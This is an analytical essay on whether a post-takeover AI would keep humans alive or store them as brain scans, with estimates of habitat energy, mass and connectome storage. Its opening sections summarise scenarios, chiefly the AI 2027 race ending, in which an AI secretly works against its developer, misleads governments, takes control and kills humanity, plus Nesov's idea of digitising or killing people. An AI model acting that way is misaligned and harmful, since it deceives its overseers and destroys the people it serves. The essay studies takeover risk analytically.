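An AI would have a reason to scan people only if it had a use for what they know. If it wanted only that information, a living brain would be a poor storage device, because it needs a living body, forgets things, and rarely lasts a century. But living people keep producing new information, which a record made earlier would not include. An AI that wanted to know what people would do next would have to keep them alive or run them as emulations.

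### The race ending

The best-known version of this outcome is the race ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with two endings by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains an AI called Agent-4 to do AI research. Agent-4 comes to want successful research, knowledge and influence, and cares about people's preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on anyway because a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims.

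By mid-2028, Agent-5 is far more capable than any human, and officials almost always follow its advice. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AIs plan the factories and the usual regulations don't apply. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month, and their economy would double in about a year even without outside trade.

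In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The AIs instead design it as a compromise between their own aims. It waits before turning against people, because waiting makes success more certain. Meanwhile most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people come to trust Consensus-1.

By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and the only room left is where people live. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand there. For about three months it builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then finds people too much of an obstacle and kills them all. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

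In one scenario, by 2035 machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space to form rings of satellites around the Sun. Datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover Earth's surface. A memory bank holds the genomes of all animals and plants, including humans, with brain scans where appropriate. This is close to the collection that Moravec hoped for, but nobody consented to being stored in it.

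"AI 2027" doesn't explain why the AI wants the scans, beyond "study or revival", or estimate their cost. In a note on the scanning, the AI Futures Project says only that "arguably" few people actually died. Agent-4 may want the scans because of its desire for knowledge, which would satisfy Bostrom's condition even if Agent-4 had no concern for the people scanned.

Two other notes suggest that the AI would have lost little by sparing people. According to one, if Earth were special to Agent-4, the AI could preserve it and take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead. According to the other, Agent-5 is in no hurry to seize power because waiting makes its takeover safer, and starting to colonise space a few years later would lose it only "a tiny sliver" of what it could ever reach. Once Consensus-1 is in control, though, waiting for people's sake would gain it nothing it wants.

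The AI in the race ending also keeps living, human-like creatures that it has engineered, as different from people as corgis are from wolves. They sit in offices all day and approve of everything, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. These creatures presumably need food, air and room, as people do. The AI therefore has the resources to keep living bodies on Earth, and it stores humans as data because it prefers other creatures.

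In the second ending, the same indifference leaves people alive because another powerful AI wants them to survive. OpenBrain slows down and builds a safer AI that wants Americans and their allies to prosper. China's AI is still misaligned, but it doesn't care much what happens on Earth, so it leaves the planet to the American AI and takes a share of the resources in space.

A reviewer in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) considers the race ending the only realistic one of the two. This supports the takeover more than the memory bank, which isn't essential to the plot. The AI Futures Project compares forecasting the actions of such capable AIs to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, so the scans are best read as an illustration of what could happen.

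### Records for sale

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI that cared about its own history might preserve people's brains, or a digital file of how their atoms were arranged, without keeping anyone alive. They doubt that a superintelligence would find people fascinating, because it could learn about the world without anything like human curiosity. Even if it did enjoy interesting things, it could probably use the same matter and energy to make things more interesting than people. They mostly expect a superintelligence to simply kill everyone, but they can't rule out that it would keep records or occasionally run emulations in a controlled setting.

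Yudkowsky and Soares then give the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living. An AI keeps records of the people it has killed and sends probes to harvest every star it can reach. Far away, the probes meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence. The aliens buy a copy of the records and use it to run digital humans for their own purposes. Those digital humans could then debate whether everyone had technically died. Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to call this a happy outcome.

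A record suits such a sale well because the AI can copy it, carry it on a small probe and sell it more than once. But the AI Futures Project mentions theoretical reasons to expect no aliens within about fifty million light years. If that is right, a probe would take roughly fifty million years or more to reach a buyer, and the AI would have to preserve the data until then.

Greenblatt also counts on trade, but as a reason for an AI to keep people alive. The two accounts can't both be right about the same buyer. A buyer who wanted information about humanity would be satisfied with a record, so the AI could kill people without losing the sale, but one who wanted humanity to be well treated would pay only if the AI had spared people. An AI can't tell from the low price of records which kind of buyer to expect.

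### Digitising everyone first

Vladimir Nesov proposes a version in which the AI cares slightly about people. In the discussion under his post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he suggests that the AI might lose least by digitising everyone at the start, letting industry expand across Earth at once, and running people as emulations or rebuilding their bodies when that became convenient. Like Soares, he wants industry to start early so that it can reach more galaxies. He estimates that every few years of delay would lose about one galaxy out of the roughly 4 billion reachable now. One galaxy is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that total.

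The plan saves time only if an AI can scan everyone faster than it can move them into shelters, and Greenblatt expects both to take about the same time. In the race ending, the AI avoids this wait by killing people before it scans them, but Nesov's AI is supposed to act for their benefit.

Digitising people first also postpones the need for resources to keep them alive, but doesn't remove it. Anyone whose body the AI rebuilt would again need food, air and a habitat, though by then the habitat might use a far smaller share of the AI's resources.

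One reader worried that an impatient superintelligence might consume the biosphere before it had developed the technology to upload anyone. Nesov agreed that a sufficiently stingy AI could skip uploading and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. AIs pretending to be humans would form the first society, so that the new people had a culture to grow up in. Nesov offered this as a rough sketch and expected a superintelligence to find a better method. This plan would need far less data than billions of brain scans. Nesov acknowledged that it would kill everyone now alive, while preserving what he calls the future of humanity.

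Nesov gives extinction a 20 per cent chance, but he uses "future of humanity" to mean all the minds that develop out of present civilisation, which in the distant future need not include any biological humans. His figure therefore doesn't imply an 80 per cent chance that the people alive at the takeover would survive it.

### From cheaper to likelier

Another of Nesov's readers thought a rich AI might give people something, but that they would have no say in what. The reader's example was Jeff Bezos, who had the Apollo 11 rocket engines raised from the sea floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. The gift is worth a little to everyone, but most people would have chosen something else. An AI might likewise give humanity storage space for brain scans.

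How likely an AI is to keep people as stored records depends on its motives and on how much it would give up for them. Suppose, for illustration, that a habitat would take a billionth of an AI's resources and records a trillionth. An AI willing to give up a hundred-billionth for people could keep only the records. An AI willing to give up a hundred-millionth could do either. It would build the habitat if it wanted people to have the lives they prefer, or keep the records if it wanted only the information in their brains. A completely indifferent AI that saw no use for the records would do neither.

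The fact that storing records takes fewer resources than keeping people alive makes records the likelier outcome only if many possible AIs would devote enough resources to do the first but not the second, or want something from people that a record can supply. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, and "AI 2027" (in its race ending) each describe an AI that wants something a record can supply, but none of them estimates how common such AIs would be.

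### Whether a record is enough

Moravec's hopes rest on the idea that a person is essentially a pattern, which a computer can store and later load into a robot. A critic in The New Atlantis finds this preposterous. A reader who replied to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raised a similar doubt about freezing brains after death. The reader argued that a copy with the same memories would be more like a twin brother, and that what mattered was the continuation of first-person experience. Nesov answered that a frozen brain needn't be revived, as long as a superintelligence could work out the mind from the atoms that remained. He explained how the information could survive, but not whether first-person experience would continue.

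Their disagreement does not change the cost of storage. But even on Moravec's view, a tape gives the person recorded no further experiences until a computer runs it. Anyone who says that records are as good as living people should therefore include the cost of running the records, or of rebuilding people's bodies and housing them, before comparing the two.

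## What it takes to keep a person alive

A person needs about 100 W of energy from food, and no technology can lower that figure much, because a body that takes in less energy than it uses eventually starves. The energy needed beyond that depends on how efficiently a habitat can use power to make food and turn waste back into air and water. Engineers have tested this since the 1960s by sealing volunteers into closed habitats, and their results show roughly what a habitat needs with human technology.

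### A day's supplies

Spacecraft designers plan for bigger and more active people than the average human. NASA's technical brief *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023) specifies an average of 3,035 kilocalories of food a day, or 147 W, and at least 2.5 litres of drinking water. It also requires cabins to stay between 18 and 27 °C. *Developing a Daily Metabolic Rate Profile for Human Exploration Missions* (Ewert, Downs and Keener, 2021) models an 82 kg astronaut who exercises hard to avoid losing muscle in weightlessness. This astronaut uses 139 W on short missions, with half an hour of exercise a day, and 148 W on long ones, with an hour and a half, and consumes 0.84 to 0.90 kg of oxygen a day. A woman lighter than 95 per cent of Japanese women would use 94 W and consume 0.57 kg of oxygen a day with half an hour of exercise.

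Ewert and colleagues assume that a person's energy use is proportional to body weight to the power of 0.75, so someone twice as heavy would use about 1.7 times as much energy. By that rule, a 60 kg person who lived like the astronaut would use 110 W, close to the world average of 104 W.

*Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (Ewert, Chen and Powell, 2022) contains NASA's common set of figures for the weight of supplies, so that engineers can compare designs using the same numbers. An older set, the 1990 design figures for Space Station Freedom, shows most clearly what makes up that weight. Freedom was an American project that later became part of the International Space Station, and National Space Society's *Regenerative Life Support* reproduces its figures. Each person would need 5 kg of supplies a day: 0.83 kg of oxygen, 0.62 kg of dry food, and 3.55 kg of water for drinking,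 for cooking and in the food itself. Washing people, clothes and dishes and flushing the toilet would take another 26 kg of water, nearly half of it for laundry.

Astronauts can manage with far less washing. For missions beyond low orbit, NASA (2023) plans for only 0.4 kg of hygiene water per person per day. Oxygen needs vary little, from 0.84 to 1.08 kg a day depending on the mission, because the body's chemistry determines how much a person needs.

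A habitat that recycled nothing would need about 1.8 tonnes of supplies per person per year at 5 kg a day, or 11 tonnes including water for washing. People return this matter as carbon dioxide, vapour, urine and faeces, which a builder with enough power can turn back into air, water and food.

### Turning power into food

The body gets its energy by combining food with oxygen to make carbon dioxide and water. Turning these back into food and oxygen takes roughly as much energy as the body got from them, so even a perfectly efficient food factory would need about 100 W per person.

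Staple crops turn less than 0.5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them into food. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently than conventional crops* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) averaged national harvests from 2017 to 2019. A square metre of wheat gave 1,390 kilocalories a year, maize 2,640, and sugar beet, the highest-yielding of the staple crops, 4,520. At 100 W, a person eats about 754,000 kilocalories a year, which is the harvest of 290 square metres of maize or 540 of wheat. If the fields receive the global average of 160 W of sunlight per square metre, the maize receives about 46,000 W to deliver 100 W of food, an efficiency of 0.2 per cent. Wheat reaches just over 0.1 per cent and sugar beet nearly 0.4.

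These percentages are low partly because they are based on a whole year's sunlight, including the months when a field is bare, and on only the part of the plant that people eat. A habitat could grow crops for more of the year and increase the share of each plant that people eat.

Microbes are another possible source of food. In the process that Leger and colleagues analysed, solar panels make electricity, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Bacteria then grow on the hydrogen and on carbon dioxide captured from the air. Farm animals can eat the dried bacteria whole. Before people eat them, a factory has to remove the nucleic acids, because the human body breaks these down into uric acid, and too much uric acid can cause gout.

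Each step from sunlight to bacterial protein loses energy. The median solar farm among the 628 in the data turned 4.9 per cent of the sunlight on its land into electricity, compared with about 20 per cent for a panel in a test, because farms leave gaps between panels and lose power to dirt, heat and wiring. Splitting water stores about 70 per cent of the electrical energy in hydrogen, and the bacteria store about 32 per cent of that as living matter. Together, these steps convert 1.1 per cent of the sunlight. Capturing carbon dioxide, making nutrients, stirring, cooling and drying take about a third of the electricity, which lowers the figure to about 0.7 per cent. Keeping only the protein lowers it to 0.4 per cent. For animal feed, which avoids that last loss, the best routes reach 0.8 per cent.

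In food energy, the process therefore yields about twice as much as maize and no more than sugar beet. Its advantage in protein is much larger. At 80 grams per person a day, one sunny hectare of panels could supply protein for more than 500 people, while a hectare of soybeans supplies enough for 40. Those 80 grams provide only about 16 W, a sixth of what a body needs, and nobody can live on protein alone, so other microbes or factory chemistry would have to supply the fats and carbohydrates. Leger and colleagues note that some bacteria already make large amounts of the main fatty acids in palm oil.

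The solar farm is the least efficient step, and a habitat that already had electricity could leave it out. The rest of the process turns about 8 per cent of its electricity into protein (0.4 per cent overall divided by 4.9 per cent for the solar farm). If a factory could make a whole diet at that efficiency, which nobody has shown, 100 W of food would take about 1.2 kW of electricity.

*Thermodynamic Constraints on Electromicrobial Protein Production* (2022) explains why comparisons between such factories and farms can mislead. Published estimates of the energy used to produce a gram of farmed protein range from 44 kilojoules for soybeans to 273 for beef, while the protein contains about 17. But these estimates omit the sunlight that grew the soybeans and the cattle feed. Farmers can treat that sunlight as free, but for an AI that wanted all the sunlight, what fell on the fields would be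 most of the energy people used.

In 2013, humanity used 1.68 × 10¹³ W, or about 2.3 kW for each of the 7.2 billion people then alive. That covers heating, transport, industry and everything else that people run on fuel or electricity. It is 23 times the energy in their food, but only a twentieth of the sunlight that would fall on a person's maize field. Making everyone's food from electricity, at 1.2 kW per person, would raise the world's energy use by about half but free nearly all the sunlight that now falls on farmland.

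### Habitats that people have lived in

Soviet scientists in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia, did the most thorough early work on closed habitats. *Bios-3* (Salisbury, Gitelson and Lisovsky, 1997) describes how it developed. In 1965 the team connected a sealed chamber of 12 cubic metres to a tank of algae under bright lamps. The algae absorbed one person's carbon dioxide and produced oxygen, but all the food and water came from outside. The team put the system's *closure*, the share of its air, water and food that it recycles, at about 20 per cent. In 1968 they began recycling water, and closure reached 80 to 85 per cent.

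The size of that jump shows a weakness of measuring closure by weight. Of the 13.1 kg that a Krasnoyarsk crew member needed each day, 10.8 kg was water. A habitat can therefore reach 83 per cent closure by recycling water alone, without growing any food. The dry weight of the food was only 0.9 kg, or 7 per cent of the total, although food supplies all of the body's energy and is the hardest part to recycle.

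The team finished BIOS-3, a 315-cubic-metre underground box of welded steel, in 1972. It eventually had 63 square metres of wheat, vegetables and chufa, a sedge whose tubers supplied oil. Crews lived in it three times: three people for six months in 1972–73, three men (one of whom left early) for four months in 1976–77, and two men for five months in 1983–84. The crews remained healthy. Recycling cut each person's daily supplies from 13.1 kg to 0.6 kg, making the system about 95 per cent closed.

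BIOS-3 drew about 400 kW of power from a hydroelectric plant on the Yenisei, mostly for xenon lamps. River water carried away the heat. In the third run, it used 200 kW per man, about 2,000 times the energy in his food.

The recycling also had gaps. Meat came in through an airlock once a month, because the scientists judged it easier to store than to produce. The crew dried and stored their faeces, and burned the inedible straw without returning its ash to the plants, so the system retained only about 20 per cent of its minerals. During the second run, nickel, aluminium, chromium and lead from solder, new steel and filters built up in the plants and their nutrient solution to 10 to 20 times their starting levels. The metals never reached harmful levels, and the build-up did not recur after the team changed the materials. In the third run, the potato crop yielded 22 grams a day instead of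 the planned 250, probably because the lamps were always on.

Salisbury and colleagues also estimated how much more plant area and light greater closure would require. At 85 per cent, a person needs 13 square metres of plants and 2 kW of light that plants can use. At 99 per cent, with all food grown inside, this rises to 56 square metres and 8.5 kW. The last 14 percentage points take more than three times as much light as the first 85, partly because animals turn so little of their feed into meat. Lamps that turned half their electricity into usable light would need 17 kW per person, less than a tenth of what BIOS-3 used but 14 times the figure for microbial food.

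Biosphere 2, a privately funded complex in Arizona, was a much larger and less tightly controlled experiment. It cost $150 million and enclosed 1.2 hectares of miniature rainforest, savanna, desert, marsh, ocean and farm under glass, with about 3,800 species. Eight people lived there for two years from September 1991. The plants grew in sunlight, and an outside power plant powered the cooling. The crew spent most of their time producing food but still had too little to eat, and each lost about 10 kg at first.

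Biosphere 2's best-known failure was the loss of oxygen, which fell from about 21 per cent of the air to about 14 before managers pumped more in. Microbes breaking down organic matter in the soil consumed oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide. Plants could have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the concrete in the structure absorbed part of it first, along with the oxygen it contained. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the most challenging problems were the restricted diet and swings in oxygen and carbon dioxide, and operators had to step in periodically. Each resident had 1,500 square metres, so Biosphere 2 is evidence that space and variety do not by themselves make a habitat stable.

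The longest recent experiment was at Lunar Palace 1, a sealed facility at Beihang University in Beijing. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a 370-day run with 98.2 per cent closure. The system recycled all the oxygen and water and grew all the plant food the crew needed. It had 120 square metres of crops, on several levels, for four people at a time, and mealworms that ate plant waste supplied some of the protein. About 27 per cent of the food by dry weight still came from outside.

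Towards the end, the Beijing team deliberately cut the power for two, three and four hours. The plants stopped absorbing carbon dioxide in the dark, so its level rose by 250 to 310 parts per million each hour. It returned to normal within a day after the lights came back, but a long power cut would have been dangerous.

The habitat ran for a year, with two crews taking turns inside for 60, 200 and 110 days. The longest continuous stay was 200 days, although *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics and sustainable lunar exploration* (Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues, 2025) describes this run as sustaining a crew of four for a full year.

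| Habitat | People and time | Growing area | Supplies from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, third run, 1983–84 | 2 for 5 months | 63 m² | 400 kW of electricity, meat, plant nutrients |
| Biosphere 2, 1991–93 | 8 for 2 years | part of a 12,000 m² site | sunlight, power for cooling, oxygen |
| Lunar Palace 1, 2017–18 | 4 at a time for 370 days | 120 m² | electricity, 27% of the food by dry weight |

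BIOS-3 and Lunar Palace 1 both had about 30 square metres of crops per person. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* describes a design for a lunar greenhouse that would feed 18 people completely from 528 square metres, or 29 each. That is a tenth of the area a person would need in a maize field. Indoor crops grow all year under strong light, and BIOS-3's wheat yielded over ten times as much per square metre as the world's farms do. Growing crops this way saves land but requires electricity.

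Such a system has little spare capacity. During an earlier 105-day run at Lunar Palace 1, according to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*, 69 square metres of plants could not absorb carbon dioxide as fast as three men produced it, but could match the output of one man and two women.

Other programmes have not gone as far. *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization for Exploration of the Solar System* describes NASA's tests of 1995–97, in which a wheat crop supplied one person's oxygen for 15 days and four people later spent 30 days in a closed chamber. Porterfield and colleagues report that NASA then cancelled and demolished BIO-PLEX, the larger habitat planned to follow. The European Space Agency has run MELiSSA, which develops the separate parts of such a system, since 1989, but has never come close to sealing people inside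 one. In 2025 only China had an official programme to build a complete closed habitat.

The International Space Station relies on chemistry and machinery instead of plants, and its food still arrives from Earth. NASA announced in 2023 that the station's equipment had reached 98 per cent water recovery. If each person uses 2.7 kg of water a day, near the low end of NASA's planning figures, the unrecovered 2 per cent comes to about 20 kg per person a year.

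Small groups have lived on mostly recycled matter for months, and in one case for two years. They always had outside power, and people could deliver spare parts or open the door. Nobody has kept a habitat closed for a generation, and the short runs are a poor guide to what would happen if someone did. In BIOS-3, some metals built up more than tenfold within four months, and they might well have become poisonous in 25 years if nobody had found the cause.

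### Which limits would bind a better builder

Gitelson and Lisovsky (2008) report in *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems* that in all their years of experiments, every breakdown was technical and none was biological. They explain that living things repair and replace themselves. An algae tank contains about 10 trillion cells, any one of which could regrow the whole population, but a broken pump stays broken until somebody fixes it. They conclude that the lifespan of the machines will limit how long the habitat lasts.

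This is the experience of one team whose longest run lasted six months, and in Biosphere 2 living things clearly did cause the oxygen loss. But if Gitelson and Lisovsky are broadly right, the main obstacle for human settlers would be small for an AI after a takeover, since an AI that could cover a planet with factories could also make pumps.

Perfect closure also matters more on a spaceship than in a shelter. Salisbury and colleagues call matter that drops out of the cycle, such as minerals left in ash, "deadlock substances", and argue that a system that can't avoid them will always need fresh supplies. But the atoms remain, so a builder with plenty of power could break down the ash and separate them, or bring in more supplies. At BIOS-3's 0.6 kg per person a day, 8.3 billion people would need about 1.8 billion tonnes of new supplies a year, less than the 2.6 billion tonnes of maize, wheat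 and rice that the world's farms already produce.

Leaks are similar. BIOS-3 lost 0.020 to 0.026 per cent of its air a day, or 7 to 10 per cent a year, and Biosphere 2 lost about 10 per cent a year. At 10 per cent a year, only 7 per cent of the original air would remain after 25 years. On Earth, pumps could replace the lost air from outside while the atmosphere remained breathable. In space, a builder would have to extract oxygen from rock, which is possible because oxygen makes up nearly half the weight of Earth's crust.

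Physics and the body set some limits that engineering can't remove. The body needs 100 W of food, enough oxygen, a narrow range of temperatures and, in space, protection from radiation. All the power that enters a habitat turns into heat that has to be removed. BIOS-3's 200 kW is 2,000 times the 100 W minimum, but nearly all of the difference comes from lamps, crops and machinery that a better builder could replace.

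### Housing everyone

Housing all 8.3 billion people would take about 29 TW if they ate microbial food, or about 160 TW if they ate crops grown under lamps. These totals allow each person 1.2 kW for microbial food or 17 kW for crops, plus 2.3 kW for other purposes, which is what the average person has now. Solar panels that turn 20 per cent of the light into electricity would have to intercept five times as much power as the habitat uses.

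| Way of living | Sunlight per person | Everyone, share of Earth's sunlight | Everyone, share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in the food alone | 0.1 kW | 0.0005% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Microbial food and present energy use | 18 kW | 0.08% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Crops under lamps and present energy use | 100 kW | 0.5% | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| BIOS-3 as built | 1,000 kW | 5% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Even four billion copies of BIOS-3, with two people in each and 1970s lamps, would need only a twentieth of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. In the two middle rows of the table, which are more realistic, the energy needed to run everyone's housing is between 0.4 and 2 trillionths of the Sun's output. This is near the bottom of Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth, but his range also allows for delay. The table leaves out both delay and the resources needed to guard people.

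The same habitats would be hard to power just after a takeover. Growing crops under lamps and keeping energy use at present levels would take about 19 kW of electricity per person, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ W for everyone, nearly ten times humanity's total energy use in 2013. Microbial food would reduce this to 2.9 × 10¹³ W, still 1.7 times that total. An AI that had taken over only the existing power stations could not move everyone indoors and feed them there. People would have to keep eating food grown in sunlit fields until the AI's power supply had grown several times over, and how long that took would affect how much is lost to delay.

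A habitat's estimated mass depends mainly on its shielding. The best-known design is the Stanford torus, a rotating wheel for 10,000 people from a 1975 NASA summer study. It would weigh about 10 million tonnes, or 1,000 tonnes per resident, and nearly all of that is lunar rock to block radiation. At the same mass per person, housing 8.3 billion people would take 8.3 × 10¹⁵ kg. That is 1.4 billionths of Earth's mass and slightly less than the mass of Phobos, Mars's larger moon. A shelter deep underground would need no added shielding. If the rest of its structure weighed as much per person as the torus's, which is about a twentieth of the torus's total, it would take about 50 tonnes per person.

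None of these structures exists, and the Stanford figure comes from a design on paper. Even if the habitats' true mass were ten times higher, it would still be far below a millionth of Earth's.

### Housing a few thousand

An AI that wanted only to prevent human extinction could keep far fewer people alive. Five thousand people who grew their crops under lamps would need about 100 megawatts of electricity, a tenth of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The solar panels supplying it would intercept about 10⁻¹⁸ of the Sun's output. A habitat with 1,000 tonnes of material per person would weigh 5 million tonnes, slightly less than the Great Pyramid of Giza.

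The smallest number of people that could sustain a population is uncertain. Small populations lose genetic variety by chance, because some people's genes don't reach the next generation. If mating is random and the population stays at N people, the expected loss is 1/(2N) of its variety per generation. A group of 50 would lose 1 per cent each generation and about a third in a thousand years, while a group of 5,000 would lose about 0.4 per cent in a thousand years. Real populations lose variety faster than this, since some people have many children and others none.

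Published estimates of how many people a long space voyage would need differ widely. In 2018 the astrophysicist Frédéric Marin and the physicist Camille Beluffi simulated a journey of more than 6,000 years and found that 98 people could be enough if strict rules on marriage and births prevented inbreeding. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people, to allow for disasters and ordinary family life. An AI could need fewer people, because it could store frozen embryos or genetic data from billions of people, and its machines could do the work that would otherwise require a large society.

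The number of people matters at least as much as the energy each person needs. Replacing BIOS-3's technology with a perfect food factory and providing no power for anything else would cut the sunlight needed per person from 1,000 kW to 0.1 kW, a factor of 10,000. Keeping 5,000 people alive instead of 8.3 billion would cut the total by a factor of 1.7 million. Five thousand people living in copies of BIOS-3 would need less than a hundredth of the energy that everyone alive now gets from food.

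An AI that gave up only enough resources to prevent human extinction might keep 5,000 people and let 99.9999 per cent of those now alive die. Housing everyone would still take only a few trillionths of the Sun's output, but an AI would do so only if it cared about each of those people and not just the survival of the species.

The population could also keep growing after the first habitats were full. If it grew by 1 per cent a year, habitats that used 100 kW of sunlight per person would need as much sunlight as Earth intercepts in about 540 years, and the Sun's whole output in about 2,700. Housing people permanently takes few resources only if somebody limits their number or the power they use, and an AI that kept everyone alive would have to decide whether to let them have as many children as they wanted.

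## How much information a brain holds and what storing it costs

An AI that stored everyone now alive would know in advance how much space it needed, because the number of records would not grow. The space depends on what each record has to contain. Estimates for one person run from about 125 megabytes, for what the person has learned, to more than 2 × 10²¹ bytes, about 20 trillion times as much, for microscope images of the whole brain. Storing only a person's memories could in principle take far less space than storing enough to run the person as an emulation later.

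The larger estimates are in exabytes (a thousand petabytes, or 10¹⁸ bytes) and zettabytes (a thousand exabytes, or 10²¹ bytes).

### What people remember

The smallest estimate comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer. In 1986, he used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and later took memory tests, and estimated from their scores how much information they had kept. People retained roughly two bits a second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, this comes to about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

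The computer scientist Ralph Merkle prefers this method to counting synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, he points out that the brain is highly redundant, so its many synapses may not all add to memory.

Landauer's figure of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, is a poor guide to the size of a record that could restore someone. Memory tests miss most of a person's skills, habits and temperament, and the bits are useful only to a brain that can already see, read and speak. An AI might keep one general model of a human brain and add 125 megabytes for each person, but nobody has shown that this would reproduce anyone, and nobody knows how to find those bits in brain tissue.

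If 125 megabytes per person were enough, storage would take few resources. Records of all 8.3 billion people would fill about one exabyte. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), large commercial data centres can hold up to several exabytes. One such centre could therefore store everyone's records.

### A petabyte of connections

Most discussions of brain records assume a much larger record, a *connectome*, or map of the brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. Its size is easy to estimate from the number of synapses and the number of bits each one needs.

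The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The number of synapses is less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and 164 trillion, give or take 17 per cent, for the neocortex (the folded outer layer) alone. A round figure of 170 trillion for the whole brain, or about 2,000 synapses per neuron, may therefore be a little low.

A file can list the synapses neuron by neuron, so for each one it has to name only the neuron on the receiving side. Every extra bit doubles the number of neurons that a label can tell apart. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, calculates that 86 billion is 2 to the power of 36.32, so each label takes about 36.3 bits. The strength of the synapse takes about 5 more. The total is then

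1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 41.3 bits = 7.0 × 10¹⁵ bits = 8.8 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

or roughly a petabyte. With 100 trillion synapses it would be 0.5 petabytes, and with 1,000 trillion about 5.

Nowinski's own method gives somewhat larger files because it rounds labels up to whole bytes and stores more about each synapse. The smallest version uses 9 bytes per synapse and records only what connects to what. The largest uses 46 bytes and adds the position and size of both sides of the synapse. For 170 trillion synapses, the total is 1.5 to 7.8 petabytes. Nowinski also tried other neuron and synapse counts from the literature, and the 72 resulting estimates range from 0.14 to 95 petabytes.

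The 5 bits for strength come from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), in which Bartol, Bromer and colleagues reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. The block was about 6 micrometres across and contained 449 synapses. In a few places, the output fibre of one neuron had formed two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses had carried the same signals, so they should have ended up equally strong if the brain sets strength precisely. Strength is hard to measure directly, but it closely follows size. In 17 such pairs from three animals, the two sizes typically varied by only about 8 per cent, although the largest synapses in the block were 60 times as big as the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that 26 different sizes could be told apart across that range, which is 4.7 bits.

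Later work mostly lowered the figure. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same block by another method and found 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.6 bits. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* reports only 5 sizes, or 2 bits, in another part of the hippocampus. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) used measurements from several mammals, including humans. It reports 2 to 3 bits in the volume or surface area of a dendritic spine, the small bump on which many synapses sit, and 4 to 5 bits in its length.

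These differences barely change the total. The connectome would take 0.81 petabytes with 2 bits for each synapse's strength and 0.98 petabytes with 10 bits. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* separates the information in a synapse's strength from the information in its choice of target, and the choice of target takes up by far the larger part of the file.

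### What compression could remove and chemistry could add

A simple list wastes part of that petabyte by recording the order of each neuron's 2,000 targets, which doesn't matter. There are 2,000 × 1,999 × … × 1 possible orders, and specifying one takes about 19,000 bits, or 9.5 bits per synapse. A program can save those bits by listing the targets in numerical order and storing only the gaps between them. This reduces the average from 41.3 bits per synapse to 31.8 and shrinks the file to 0.68 petabytes without losing any information.

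Neurons also connect mostly to their neighbours. If every target lay among the nearest 100 million neurons, a label would need 26.6 bits instead of 36.3, and both savings together would shrink the file to 0.47 petabytes. The real saving from shorter labels would be smaller, because many fibres run across the brain. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that one neuron can connect to another through 60 synapses or more, and the file would save space by listing that neuron only once.

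Simple methods like these might halve the file. To shrink it a thousandfold, an AI would have to leave details out or predict them from what all human brains have in common. Nobody knows how much detail an AI could predict, because there is no complete human connectome to test it on.

Including chemical detail would increase the storage needed. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons very well, but they reveal little about which signalling chemicals a synapse uses or which receptors receive them. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unclear which of these details a faithful emulation would need. Researchers can already label about 20 proteins in brain tissue swollen with a gel for easier imaging. Recording the amount of each of 20 proteins at every synapse, at 5 bits each, would increase the record to 3 petabytes. Recording a thousand proteins would increase it to about 100 petabytes.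 Many of these amounts probably rise and fall together, as a synapse's size and strength do, so a compressed file would need less space.

### Raw images

The images used to make a connectome take up far more storage than the connectome itself. To follow the thinnest fibres, a microscope must image the brain as cubes, called voxels, about 10 to 20 nanometres across. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels of 10 nanometres. At two bytes each, the images take 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes, or 2.4 zettabytes, about 2.7 million times the connectome's 0.88 petabytes.

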